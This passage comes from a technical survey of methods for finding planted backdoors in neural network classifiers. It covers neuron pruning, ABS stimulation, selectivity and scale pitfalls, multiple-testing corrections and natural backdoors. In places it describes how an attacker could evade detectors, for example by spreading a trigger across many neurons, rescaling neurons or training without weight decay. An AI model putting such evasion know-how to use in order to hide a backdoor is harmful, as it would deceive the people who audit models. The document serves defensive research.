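Iwahana and colleagues report that the scores used by existing defences, including ANP, often agree poorly with the trigger-activated change. Sensitivity also depends on how the attacker trained the network. When Wu and colleagues applied ANP to an attack that adds a faint signal to the whole image, it pruned 328 neurons at a poisoning rate of 5% and 466 at 10%.

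### Pruning defences across attacks

BackdoorBench allows a broader comparison. Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 16 defences on four datasets and four network architectures, with five poisoning rates, for a total of 11,492 evaluations. One of their measures is the defence effectiveness rating,

DER = (max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1) / 2,

where ΔASR is the fall in the attack success rate and ΔACC the fall in clean accuracy. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that removes a perfect backdoor at no cost scores 1.

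By this measure, ANP did very well on the three datasets with smaller images or fewer classes (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs) and much worse on Tiny ImageNet. Most defences worked against the BadNets patch, but all of them were less effective against an attack that blends a second image into the original.

Wu and colleagues also varied the main setting of each defence, using CIFAR-10 and two of the attacks. For ANP, CLP and the entropy test described earlier, the pruning setting very strongly affected both the attack success rate and clean accuracy. This makes the setting hard to choose for a defender without triggered images, who can measure the accuracy lost at each setting but can't tell whether the backdoor has gone.

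The table shows Iwahana and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for individual attacks as the attack success rate after each defence, with clean accuracy in brackets. CLP uses no data and searches for neurons with large weights.

| Trigger | No defence | Fine-Pruning | CLP | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 100% (93.8%) | 100% (93.7%) | 33.1% (91.3%) | 2.7% (87.9%) |
| Pattern designed to excite chosen neurons | 100% (94.0%) | 2.1% (93.5%) | 1.2% (84.0%) | 100% (89.0%) |
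| Second image blended in | 99.9% (93.3%) | 14.0% (93.1%) | 30.5% (90.1%) | 91.1% (89.7%) |
| Slight warping of the image | 99.6% (93.4%) | 0.8% (93.4%) | 100% (10.2%) | 1.5% (92.7%) |
| Different trigger for each image | 98.8% (93.6%) | 0.3% (93.4%) | 7.4% (90.2%) | 0.8% (89.1%) |
| Trigger learned together with the weights | 100% (94.3%) | 0.2% (93.9%) | 3.9% (88.6%) | 99.9% (90.8%) |

Fine-Pruning and ANP gave nearly opposite results on four of the six attacks. ANP removed the fixed-patch attack, which Fine-Pruning did not affect, but largely failed on three attacks that Fine-Pruning removed or greatly weakened. This suggests that the neurons that are dormant on clean inputs differ from those that are sensitive to weight changes, although Fine-Pruning also retrains the network, which may explain part of the difference in results.

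ANP looks less effective in the tests by Iwahana and colleagues than BackdoorBench's findings on small images would suggest. It left an average attack success rate of 59.4% on traffic signs and 80.9% on Tiny ImageNet, where it also cut accuracy from 62.2% to 36.9%. The two studies used different attacks and settings, and Iwahana and colleagues were promoting a rival method. Both sets of results may be correct, because ANP is so sensitive to its settings. Both studies found that it does poorly on Tiny ImageNet.

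A single score can hide the accuracy lost to pruning. Against the warping attack on traffic signs, ANP cut the attack success rate from 97.1% to zero, but accuracy also fell from 94.0% to 84.4%. The score is still 0.94, even though the network now misreads almost one more sign in every ten. Reporting the two rates separately is safer.

### Artificial Brain Stimulation

*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019) stimulates selected neurons in a neural network and observes the response, much as neuroscientists have long done in brains with an electric current. The method, called Artificial Brain Stimulation, takes a network and at least one clean image per class. It assumes that stimulating a single neuron can be enough to raise the target logit.

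The test begins by running a clean image through the network and recording the activations in a layer. It then picks one neuron, holds the others in that layer at their recorded values, and reruns the later layers with the chosen neuron set to a range of values. This gives a curve for each class showing how its logit depends on the neuron's activation. In the researchers' illustration, raising a neuron's activation from 20, its value on a clean image, to 70 lifts the target class's output from 0.1 to 1.2.

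In a ReLU network these curves consist of straight segments. One could calculate them exactly, but the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers. ABS therefore samples the curve and adds points wherever three neighbouring ones don't lie roughly on a line, to avoid missing a narrow peak.

The next step is to score the neurons. For neuron j and class c, the lift is

L_c(j) = min_x [ max_u s_c(x; a_j = u) − s_c(x) ],

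where x ranges over the clean images that do not belong to class c, s_c(x) is the ordinary logit, and s_c(x; a_j = u) is the logit with the neuron's activation set to u. The neuron's score is its largest lift minus its second largest.

The score uses the minimum over images on the assumption that a trigger works on any image it is added to. A neuron that raises "tabby cat" only when the image already shows fur therefore gets a low score. The subtraction gives a low score to neurons that represent features shared by several classes. For example, a neuron that raises "tabby cat" by 9 and "dog" by 8 scores 1, while one that raises "tabby cat" by 9 and every other class by at most 1 scores at least 8.

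ABS then takes the ten highest-scoring neurons and tries to reconstruct a trigger for each. It searches for a small patch that raises the neuron's activation as much as possible while changing the other neurons in the layer as little as possible. To cover triggers such as photo filters, it can instead search for a simple transformation of the whole image. It then applies each reconstructed trigger to clean images not used in the search and measures what fraction switch to the same class. The network is suspect if this fraction is unusually high compared with the fractions for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

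#### Results

Liu, Lee and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks. In most groups of backdoored networks, the reconstructed triggers worked on all or nearly all images. The lowest success rate was 77%, for an object detector whose clean counterpart scored 5%. ABS usually confirmed several neurons per network, with averages between 2 and 8, and a trigger reconstructed from any one of them could work. Ablating only one of these neurons might therefore leave the backdoor intact.

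Clean networks also sometimes scored highly. In two of the CIFAR-10 architectures, the highest rate for a clean network was 80%, while the lowest for a group of backdoored networks was 90%. With one image per class, the CIFAR-10 test used only ten images, so one image could account for that gap. Some of the high-scoring patterns from clean networks resembled antlers and made the networks output "deer". Most deer photographs in CIFAR-10 show antlers, and the networks had learned to rely on them.

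The researchers also report that ABS outperforms Neural Cleanse. Neural Cleanse identified the target class in 60 to 73% of the networks with pixel triggers when it had the full CIFAR-10 training set, and in 7 to 27% when it had one image per class. The corresponding figures for ABS are 98 to 100%, but these are the average success rates of its reconstructed triggers, not shares of networks. ABS is probably better, but these figures don't show by how much.

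ABS's results depend on the limit it sets for the size of the reconstructed trigger. With the usual limit of 6% of the image, the reconstruction of a trigger that covered 25% worked on only 40% of images. Raising the limit to 25% increased the success rate to 100%. Backdoors that affect only one class of image are also harder to detect. ABS found nine out of ten of these, but it again raised a false alarm for "deer" in a clean network.

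An attacker who knows about ABS could try to spread the backdoor over many neurons. The researchers trained networks to even out the activations within a layer, or to keep activations similar on triggered and clean images. They still detected all of these networks, but had to check the top 40 neurons instead of the top 10.

The researchers scanned 30 networks downloaded from a public collection. A reconstructed pattern made one age classifier assign 88% of 1,000 test images to the same age group, while the rates for the other 14 age classifiers ranged from 11 to 57%. The researchers could not know how the classifier's owner had trained it, so they call it suspicious or at least faulty.

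BackdoorBench doesn't include ABS among its 27 defence and detection methods, so it offers no independent check on these results.

### How interventions mislead

Setting a neuron to zero can break a backdoor even if the trigger doesn't affect that neuron. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on every image, with or without the patch, and a weight of 0.5 on the "tabby cat" logit. It always adds 5 to that logit, and a bias of −5 cancels this out. On the patched dog, the logits are 7 for "tabby cat" and 4 for "dog". Setting the neuron to zero lowers the "tabby cat" logit to 2, so the network outputs "dog". The neuron then looks like part of the backdoor, although the patch doesn't change its activation. Setting it to its clean mean instead, as described earlier, would avoid this mistake.

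The same ablation would take 5 off the "tabby cat" logit for real tabby cats. If pruning stops the network from ever outputting the target class, the attack success rate falls to zero, but overall accuracy may barely change. Losing one of 43 equally common traffic signs lowers accuracy by about 2.3 percentage points. In a face recogniser with 1,283 equally common people, the drop is less than 0.1 points. The analyst should therefore measure accuracy on the target class separately.

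Anyone testing a flagged neuron should also check how the network classifies triggered images once the backdoor has gone. Wu and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of triggered images that the network assigns to their true class. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, robust accuracy and the attack success rate usually added up to nearly 100% after a defence, so most images that no longer went to the target class were classified correctly. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the sum was usually well below that. The researchers attribute this to the larger number of classes. Even an untampered network of the type they used correctly classifies only 71% of clean images on CIFAR-100 and 58% on Tiny ImageNet, so the useful comparison is between the network's accuracy on the same images with and without the trigger.

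A backdoor can also share features with the ordinary task. If a neuron that detects corners supplies most of the input to the patch detector, ablating it weakens the backdoor, but the network may also use that neuron to recognise road signs. The neuron is then a cause of the backdoor but isn't specific to it. Ablating it would also lower the correct logits on clean images, and this drop may be detectable before it is large enough to change any predictions.

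Stimulation has the opposite weakness, because almost any neuron can change the answer if its activation is high enough. On the clean dog photograph, "tabby cat" scores 3 lower than "dog". A neuron in the last hidden layer with a weight of 0.1 on "tabby cat" and none on "dog" would change the answer to "tabby cat" at any activation above 30. If no real image raises the neuron's activation above 2, the experiment has put the network in a state that never occurs in use.

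In a digit network, Liu, Lee and colleagues found an ordinary neuron and a backdoor neuron with similar stimulation curves. The ordinary neuron's activation never exceeded 1.8 on any input, including triggered ones, and at that level it did not raise the output for any class. A triggered input drove the backdoor neuron to 10.4. Limiting stimulation to the range seen on clean images could miss a backdoor neuron, which may be dormant on those images, so ABS looks for an input that produces the activation. In one CIFAR-10 architecture, the reconstructed patterns raised the confirmed neurons by an average of 102 times their starting activation, while the rejected candidates rose by at most 7.6 times.

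### Reading the result of an ablation

A high attack success rate after pruning does not always mean the backdoor has survived. Iwahana and colleagues report that, for the warping attack, CLP left a success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of 10.2%. A network that labelled every CIFAR-10 image as the target class would have almost exactly these figures. The table gives the four possible outcomes of ablating a group of flagged neurons, assuming the analyst has also tested random and activity-matched groups.

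| Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | What the analyst may conclude | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays | The backdoor depends on these neurons, if the control groups had much less effect. The learned rule may still be innocent. | Accuracy on the target class, robust accuracy, and ablation to the clean mean |
| Falls | Falls | The backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task, or the ablation has damaged the network generally. | Smaller groups, other layers, and control groups that cost as much accuracy |
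| Stays | Stays | The backdoor can work without these neurons. They may be irrelevant, or others may be able to replace them. | Larger groups, and stimulation of the same neurons on clean images |
| Stays | Falls | The ordinary task depends on these neurons. The test gives no evidence that the backdoor does. | Whether the network now outputs the target class for clean images too |

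## Innocent reasons for unusual activation or contribution

Networks without backdoors also contain neurons with unusually high activation frequency or contribution. Some serve ordinary functions, and others stand out only because of how the analyst measured them. An analyst should rule out these explanations before treating a flagged neuron as evidence of a backdoor.

### Neurons specialised for one class

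A classifier has to tell its classes apart, so training often produces neurons that respond mainly to one class. A neuron that detects striped fur may be active on most images labelled "tabby cat" and inactive on most others, and it may have a large weight on that class's logit. A neuron that detects a backdoor's trigger patch shows much the same pattern in a poisoned training set, because every patched image is also labelled "tabby cat".

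Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this specialisation with a selectivity index,

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. The index is 0 if the averages are the same for every class and 1 if only one class activates the neuron. In the earlier training set of 1,000 photographs, the perfect patch detector activates on a quarter of the images labelled "tabby cat" and on nothing else, so its index is 1. A fur detector that averages 4 on tabby cats and 0.5 on everything else has an index of 0.78. Both would rank near the top of their layer.

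The earlier check on real members of the target class distinguishes the fur detector from the patch detector, because the fur detector is active on nearly all trusted photographs of tabby cats and the patch detector is active on none of them.

This check fails if the same neuron responds to both the trigger and the target class. Sikka and colleagues report that the trigger neurons in backdoored networks are also active on clean inputs of the target class, so on clean data they look like ordinary class neurons. The analyst would then have to ablate the neuron and measure the attack success rate and the accuracy on the target class.

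#### Does selectivity predict importance?

A network does not necessarily depend most on its most selective neurons. Morcos and colleagues tested whether selectivity predicts importance in three untampered networks by ablating one unit at a time and measuring how much the loss on test images rose. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective channels tended to matter less. This negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a network trained on ImageNet, removing selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones.

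Averaging over all classes can hide serious damage to one of them. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit does little harm on average, but it often does significant harm to a few classes. Selectivity predicted that harm reasonably well. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a weaker link. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy for any class had a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective units were critical for one class, but many others were unimportant.

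Redundancy explains part of the disagreement. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study in which removing units one at a time gave results that agreed with Morcos and colleagues, but removing several together suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) cites earlier work in which removing two neurons together often did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

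*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablation also cannot show whether a network needed to learn selective neurons, because it tests only what the trained network relies on. Researchers can test the need by adding a term to the training loss that discourages or encourages selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* concludes from such experiments that networks do not have to learn selective neurons and that learning them sometimes makes a network worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that ablating selective neurons does more damage in the early epochs (passes through the training data) than in later ones.

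A neuron's selectivity helps a backdoor analyst identify which class it responds to, but is a poor guide to how much the network depends on it. Clean networks normally contain highly selective neurons whose removal changes almost nothing. Selectivity also rises with depth, and Morcos and colleagues found much more of it in networks trained without batch normalisation, so the analyst should compare neurons from the same layer of networks with the same design.

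### Neurons that are always active

Some neurons have nearly the same activation on every input. If m is a neuron's average activation on clean inputs and w is its weight on a logit, its contribution on input x splits into two parts:

w a(x) = w m + w (a(x) − m).

The part w m is the same for every input, so it acts like a bias. Adding it to the logit's bias and subtracting m from the neuron's activation would leave every prediction unchanged. Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 9.8 and 10.2 and its weight is 0.5. The constant part of its contribution is 5, and the rest stays between -0.1 and 0.1. By total contribution, this neuron would rank far above one that adds 1.5 to the logit for images of tabby cats and nothing for other images, although only the second helps to recognise a tabby cat. As an extreme case, some transformers have a few activations that are enormous on almost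 any input.

Some neurons are active on every input in every group, and their activation varies little relative to its mean. Subtracting the mean activation on clean inputs before computing the contribution removes the constant part of the activation. Comparing the same inputs with and without the trigger also cancels it.

Ablating to the mean also removes only the varying part, but it can do more damage than ablating to zero. Morcos and colleagues found that it did significantly more damage when they removed growing numbers of channels from networks trained on CIFAR-10. A likely reason is that many neurons are inactive most of the time. A neuron with an activation of 10 on a tenth of images and 0 on the rest has a mean of 1, a value it never takes. Setting it to 1 changes the calculation for every image, while setting it to 0 changes it for only a tenth of them. Zero is therefore the better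 replacement value for neurons that are usually off, although the mean suits those that are always on.

### Unbalanced samples and odd inputs

A neuron's activation frequency over a set of inputs is an average of its frequencies on the individual classes,

f = Σ_c π_c f_c,

where π_c is the share of the inputs that belong to class c and f_c is the frequency within that class. If the shares differ between two sets, the overall frequency can change even if the neuron responds to each class exactly as before. Suppose a neuron activates on 90% of horses and 2% of everything else. In a clean sample with 10% horses, its frequency is 10.8%. In a suspect sample with 30% horses, it is 28.4%. The frequency has nearly tripled without a trigger.

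The analyst can expose this by computing the frequency for each class separately, then averaging with the same class shares for both samples. The neuron's activation frequency is then 10.8% in each. Average contributions should be adjusted the same way. If the labels might be poisoned, the analyst should sort the images by what they show instead of by label. Differences within a class need a separate check. For example, if the suspect photographs of horses were mostly taken at night, the analyst would have to compare them with other night photographs of horses.

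A single odd input, such as a blurred photograph, a frame from a faulty camera or an unfamiliar breed of dog, can also push many neurons outside their usual range. Because triggered inputs are usually rare, false alarms on clean inputs can outnumber correct warnings. The best detector built by Vyas and colleagues flagged 92% of triggered episodes and 3% of clean ones. If one episode in 1,000 contained the trigger, the detector would flag 92 triggered episodes and about 3,000 clean ones in every 100,000, so only about 3% of its warnings would be correct.

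To distinguish a backdoor from an innocent cause, an analyst can check whether the flagged inputs share both a pattern and a predicted class, then copy the pattern onto ordinary inputs. A trigger patch would cause the network to classify most of them as the target class. Blurring ordinary photographs would also cause mistakes, but usually across several classes.

### Neurons that respond to several patterns

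One neuron can respond to unrelated patterns, such as cat fur and car grilles. Sikka and colleagues call such neurons "poly-semantic". An innocent poly-semantic neuron can look a lot like a trigger detector. If this neuron has a large weight on "tabby cat", a photograph of a car with no cat in it activates the neuron and raises the "tabby cat" logit. The network still classifies the photograph as "car" because other neurons outweigh this contribution.

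The analyst can group the images that activate the neuron most strongly and check how the network labels each group. The network still labels the cars "car", but it would label patched dogs "tabby cat". The analyst can also remove the neuron. This doesn't change the label for the cars, but if the neuron carries a backdoor, removing it may change the label for patched dogs back to "dog".

A backdoor can also use neurons that do ordinary work. Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, removed filters one at a time from ResNet-18 networks that carried six different backdoors. They measured how each removal changed the loss on clean images with their true labels and on triggered images with the attacker's label. Removing a "backdoor" filter mainly raises the triggered loss, and removing a "clean" filter mainly raises the clean loss. They found "hybrid"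 filters, whose removal raises both, and "redundant" ones, whose removal has little effect on either.

By this test, the neuron for fur and grilles would count as clean, because removing it doesn't affect a backdoor. An analyst without triggered images can measure only the clean loss, so they can't tell clean filters from hybrid ones.

### The scale of a neuron

Li and colleagues also found that most backdoor filters had larger weights than clean filters whose removal had the same effect on the clean loss. Weight size can be misleading, though, because the scale of a ReLU neuron is partly arbitrary.

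Take a neuron with incoming weights w and bias b, so that its activation on input x is a = ReLU(w · x + b). It passes this activation to neuron k in the next layer through the outgoing weight v_k. Now multiply w and b by a positive number c and divide every v_k by c. Because c is positive, it comes straight through ReLU:

a′ = ReLU(c (w · x + b)) = c · ReLU(w · x + b) = c a.

The signal to the next layer is

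(v_k / c) · (c a) = v_k a,

the same as before. Every later neuron receives the same input, so the network computes the same function. But the neuron's activation is now c times as large. Its gradient shrinks by the same factor, because a = a′/c and therefore

∂s/∂a′ = (∂s/∂a) · (∂a/∂a′) = (1/c) ∂s/∂a.

In gradient times activation the two factors cancel:

a′ · ∂s/∂a′ = c a · (1/c) ∂s/∂a = a · ∂s/∂a.

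The activation frequency above zero also stays the same, since c a is positive exactly when a is. The frequency above any other threshold t changes, because c a exceeds t when a exceeds t/c. The table applies a factor of 10 to the third neuron in the earlier four-neuron example.

| Quantity, with the trigger present | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 4.0 | 40 |
| Trigger-activated change | 3.9 | 39 |
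| Gradient of the target logit | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Gradient times activation | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Active above 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Active above 10 | No | Yes |

The backdoor is identical in both columns. A test based on raw activations or on the trigger-activated change could therefore flag a harmless neuron with a large scale. It could also miss a backdoor neuron that an attacker scaled down before handing over the network. Pruning by peak activation, described earlier, has this weakness.

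Analysts usually correct for a neuron's scale by subtracting its mean activation on clean inputs and dividing by its standard deviation on those inputs. Rescaling the neuron by c multiplies both by c, so the result doesn't change. Rescaling also doesn't affect the selectivity index, the entropy and batch-normalisation tests of Zheng and colleagues, or the effect of ablating a neuron to zero or to its mean. If a neuron's activation is zero on every clean input, its standard deviation is also zero, so the analyst has to standardise its pre-activation instead.

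Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, makes a neuron's scale less arbitrary. Let A be the sum of the squared incoming weights, including the bias, and B the sum of the squared outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing ones by c changes the penalty from A + B to c²A + B/c². The penalty is smallest when c² = √(B/A), which makes the two terms equal. Training with weight decay therefore favours one scale for each neuron, so larger weights suggest a stronger path through it.

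Li and colleagues assume that whoever trained the network used weight decay or something similar. An attacker can train without it, or rescale the neurons afterwards. Batch normalisation also makes weight size less informative, since it cancels any change in the overall size of a filter's incoming weights. Li and colleagues found that, even without such countermeasures, penalising large weights did not fully remove some of the more advanced backdoors, whose filters may have smaller weights.

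### Testing thousands of neurons at once

If an analyst examines enough neurons, some will look extreme by chance. Suppose a layer has 4,096 neurons, and the analyst gives each a score and flags those more than three standard deviations above the layer's average. If the scores follow a bell curve, the chance that any one neuron exceeds this limit is 0.00135. The expected number of flags in a clean network is

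4,096 × 0.00135 ≈ 5.5.

If the neurons are independent, the chance of at least one flag is more than 99%, so the rule would mark nearly every clean network as suspicious.

Real scores often have heavier tails than a bell curve, so extreme values are more common. For example, a Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of its mean, has a share of ½ exp(−3√2), or about 0.0072, more than three standard deviations above the mean. The expected number of flags then rises to about 29. Making more comparisons also produces more flags. If the analyst scores each of the 4,096 neurons against each of ten classes, the expected number under a bell curve is about 55.

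The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. For a 5% chance over 4,096 neurons, a neuron is flagged only if its p-value is below 0.05/4,096, or about 0.000012. On a bell curve, this threshold is 4.2 standard deviations instead of three. For the 256 neurons that Vyas and colleagues tested at the 5% level, the corrected level would be about 0.0002. The correction works even if the neurons depend on one another, but it can miss a backdoor spread over many neurons that are each slightly unusual.

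The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false flags among all the flags. The analyst computes a p-value for each neuron (the chance of a score at least that extreme if nothing unusual is going on) and sorts the m values from smallest to largest. They then find the largest k for which

p_(k) ≤ k q / m

and flag the first k neurons, where q is the acceptable share of false flags. If q is 5% and k turns out to be 20, the twentieth p-value can be as high as 0.00024, about twenty times the Bonferroni limit. On average, about one of the 20 flags would be false. The basic procedure assumes that the tests are independent or positively related.

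Both corrections need accurate p-values, and those calculated from a bell curve are inaccurate if the scores have heavy tails. An analyst with triggered and clean versions of the same inputs can avoid assuming a bell curve by using a permutation test. They randomly swap the two versions within each pair, recompute every neuron's average change, and record the largest change in the layer. They repeat this 1,000 times and set the cut-off at the value that only 5% of these largest changes exceed. They should standardise each neuron's values before starting, so that one neuron with a large scale doesn't set the cut-off for all the others.

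Testing the flagged neurons on new inputs removes flags caused by an unlucky sample of inputs. But a neuron may also have an unusually high activation frequency just because of the random weights training started from. That neuron will be just as unusual on new inputs, and only a comparison with other clean networks will show that such neurons are common.

### Shortcuts and natural backdoors

A clean network can also contain a rule that works like a backdoor, though nobody planted it. This can happen through shortcut learning, the tendency of networks to rely on simple cues that happen to predict the labels in the training data, such as the date stamps on the tabby cat photographs in an earlier example. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a study of language models that process computer code, found that the models relied too heavily on words statistically associated with a label and too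 little on what the program did. Adding such a word to a program can then change the model's answer.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, call such rules natural backdoors. An accurate network has one if a fixed transformation makes it assign most inputs to a target class while a person would still see the original class. They searched 56 normally trained models from public collections and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, covering 0.9% of the image, made one ImageNet model give the same wrong answer on 94% of 50,000 images. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews reversed 90% of a sentiment classifier's outputs.

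Tao and colleagues defined natural triggers broadly, accepting any that was no larger than the corresponding trigger in a published attack. On 20 CIFAR-10 models, natural patches worked on 88% of images on average. Replacing half of the image with part of an image from another class worked on almost 100%, which they do not find surprising. The slight-warping trigger had no real natural counterpart and worked on only 32% on average, perhaps because such distortions don't occur in ordinary photographs.

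To find out where natural backdoors come from, researchers constructed triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on models with other architectures trained on the same data. Most still worked on more than 70% of images. Triggers that changed the style of the whole image worked on only about half of the images in three of the other models, still above the 10% expected from guessing. The researchers conclude that the training data are the main cause.

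Methods designed for planted backdoors mostly fail on natural ones. Activation clustering did not detect the triggered inputs, and Fine-Pruning and ANP hardly weakened the backdoors. Tao and colleagues explain this by saying that natural triggers use features the network also needs for its normal task. Retraining a CIFAR-10 network on patches generated during training was more effective. It cut the success rate of natural patches from 95% to 27%, but also lowered accuracy from 93.1% to 91.0%.

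#### Telling natural triggers from planted ones

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government programme on backdoor detection, warns that detectors may flag clean models as backdoored if the models have natural triggers. It adds that ordinary sampling bias in the training data can be enough to create the false correlations that produce these triggers.

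Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) report in *EX-RAY* that up to 40% of 552 clean models in a TrojAI competition contained natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. In one clean model, two classes of artificial road signs were both blue octagons and differed only in a small symbol at the centre. ABS, the stimulation method described earlier, reconstructed a pattern resembling that symbol and reported a backdoor. Putting the symbol on one sign changes the model's answer to the other class because the symbol is the actual difference between the two classes.

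They compared this model with one that contained a planted backdoor. In each model, they measured the distance between the average activations for real target-class images and for images from the other class with the reconstructed trigger. A natural trigger consists of target-class features, so the distance should be smaller in the clean model. Instead, it was 0.74 in the clean model and 0.59 in the backdoored one. With only the neurons that DeepLIFT rated as most important, the distances were nearly equal, at 0.21 and 0.22, so neither activation nor contribution separated the two models.

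EX-RAY looks for the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes two classes, V and T. Copying these neurons' activations from T images to V images must change the network's answer from V to T, and copying them the other way must change it from T to V. EX-RAY then runs the same search on V images with and without the reconstructed trigger. If the two sets of neurons overlap substantially, the trigger works through the ordinary difference between the classes, and EX-RAY treats it as natural.

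Across three rounds of the competition, this method removed 78 to 100% of the false alarms that ABS raised on clean models. It also increased the number of missed backdoors by up to 30%, because some planted triggers resemble real class features. The method needs samples without the trigger. If the analyst took the "tabby cat" images from a poisoned training set, the patch might count as one of the features that separate tabby cats from dogs.

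### Why activations cannot show intent

Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that their active-paths method cannot distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting or a correlation between features, and say that other detection methods share many of its limitations. A planted time-to-live value produces a distinct cluster of records, but a quirk of the computer network where the benign traffic was recorded might also produce one.

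Better measurements of the neurons would still not show whether a backdoor came from an attack or an accident. An attacker might add 100 patched photographs labelled "tabby cat" to a training set, while a faulty labelling program adds the same files with the same labels to an identical copy of that set. Training on each dataset with the same settings and random seed gives two networks with the same weights, and therefore the same activations and contributions on every input.

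*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature without some knowledge of how the training data are structured. Every detection method therefore relies on an assumption about how the two differ, even if its designers don't state it. The paper's own method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and has theoretical guarantees if that is true. An attacker could try to evade it by planting a weaker backdoor, and the method could mistake a strong innocent shortcut for a backdoor.

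Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as records of who supplied the data or labels that contradict the images, although some attacks leave every label correct. Researchers disagree about how much intent matters. Tao and colleagues consider natural backdoors as dangerous as planted ones because an attacker can exploit both. Liu, Shen and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are inevitable when classes are similar, so users can keep a model that has one and take precautions, but that nobody should use a model with a planted backdoor because it is malicious. If a small sticker can change a sign detector's answer, the detector is a safety problem on the road whether or not anyone planted the weakness, but intent matters more when deciding whether to trust the supplier again.

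### Choosing what to compare a neuron with

The easiest comparison is with other neurons in the same layer, since it needs no extra data or models. But those neurons have different functions and scales, and a backdoor that uses many of them distorts the comparison. Suppose ordinary neurons have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 30% of the layer's neurons belong to the backdoor and have a score of 3. The layer's mean is then 0.9 and its standard deviation about 1.6, so the backdoor neurons are only 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, and a threshold of three standard deviations would miss them all. Using the median instead of the mean reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

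Comparing a neuron's behavior on inputs with and without the trigger controls for its scale and any constant contribution. But even if the inputs are otherwise identical, the comparison can't show how strongly a clean network would react to the trigger.

The analyst needs clean models trained by the same recipe with different random seeds to see how many selective neurons, chance outliers and shortcuts the recipe produces without an attacker. One clean model isn't enough, because training runs vary. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on the same CIFAR-10 images, changing only the initial weights, the order of the images and the learning rate. The networks differed considerably in how much they relied on single units, and those that generalised best were less sensitive to ablation than those that generalised worst. The researchers varied the learning rate to get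 a wide range of results, so different seeds alone would probably produce a smaller spread.

The number of clean reference models also limits how confident the analyst can be. If the suspect model is clean and was trained the same way, it has a 1 in n + 1 chance of scoring higher than all n reference models. The analyst needs 19 reference models to bring this chance down to 5%.

The training data for the reference models are harder to choose. Natural triggers often carry over between models trained on the same data, so training the reference models on a trusted copy of the original dataset helps to identify these triggers. A pattern that also works on those models probably comes from the original data. But reference models trained on the suspect dataset itself will learn any backdoor in it, and a planted trigger will look natural. Models trained on a different dataset may learn different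 shortcuts, so a natural trigger in the suspect model could look planted.

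## Scanning a model when no triggered examples are available

Someone who downloads a trained network usually has no input that carries the trigger. But if they have some clean images, they can run the network on them, alter its activations or weights, and look for behaviour that is rare in clean networks. ABS does this by stimulating one neuron at a time. Several other methods rely on contribution scores, on how often a method selects a neuron, or on the weights. They all produce a score for the whole network, which the analyst then has to interpret.

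### Ghost neurons

Sikka and colleagues at SRI International start from their observation that the neurons behind a backdoor are also active on some clean inputs. They call these "ghost neurons" because their activity indicates a trigger even when the image doesn't contain one.

Their method finds such neurons by counterfactual attribution, which measures how much a neuron contributes to a class that the network did not predict. For a photograph of a dog, an ordinary attribution divides up the "dog" logit. A counterfactual attribution divides up the "tabby cat" logit for the same photograph, even though that logit is lower. The score of neuron j for class k is an average over a set X of clean images,

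α_k(j) = (1/|X|) Σ_{x ∈ X} A_k(j, x),

where A_k(j, x) is the neuron's contribution to class k on image x. The researchers computed it for the last hidden layer, using either integrated gradients or gradient times activation.

The earlier four-neuron example shows when this works. The third neuron detects the trigger and has a weight of 3.0 on the target logit. If its average activation on clean images is 1.0, its contribution is 3.0 and it ranks first. If the average is 0.1, its contribution is 0.3 and it ranks behind two ordinary neurons. If it never activates on clean images, its contribution is zero.

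The method therefore depends on backdoor neurons being active on clean images. Sikka and colleagues give an example of a backdoored network in which the neurons with high attributions on triggered images also have high counterfactual attributions on clean ones. For one of these neurons, a heat map highlights both the trigger and other parts of the image. But the method's ranking could miss backdoor neurons that are dormant on clean images, like those that Fine-Pruning removed.

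#### Exciting the top neurons

After ranking the neurons for a class, the researchers set the highest-ranked ones to twice the largest activation in the layer. They gradually extend this to more neurons and record the network's accuracy on clean images at each step.

In the four-neuron example, the largest clean activation is 3.0, so the new value is 6.0. Raising the third neuron from 0.1 to 6.0 adds 17.7 to the target logit, enough to change the prediction on almost any image. Raising the fourth neuron from 3.0 to 6.0 adds only 1.5. If a few neurons carry the backdoor, accuracy should fall sharply as soon as they are excited, whereas it should fall more gradually in a clean network because the evidence for a class is usually spread over more neurons.

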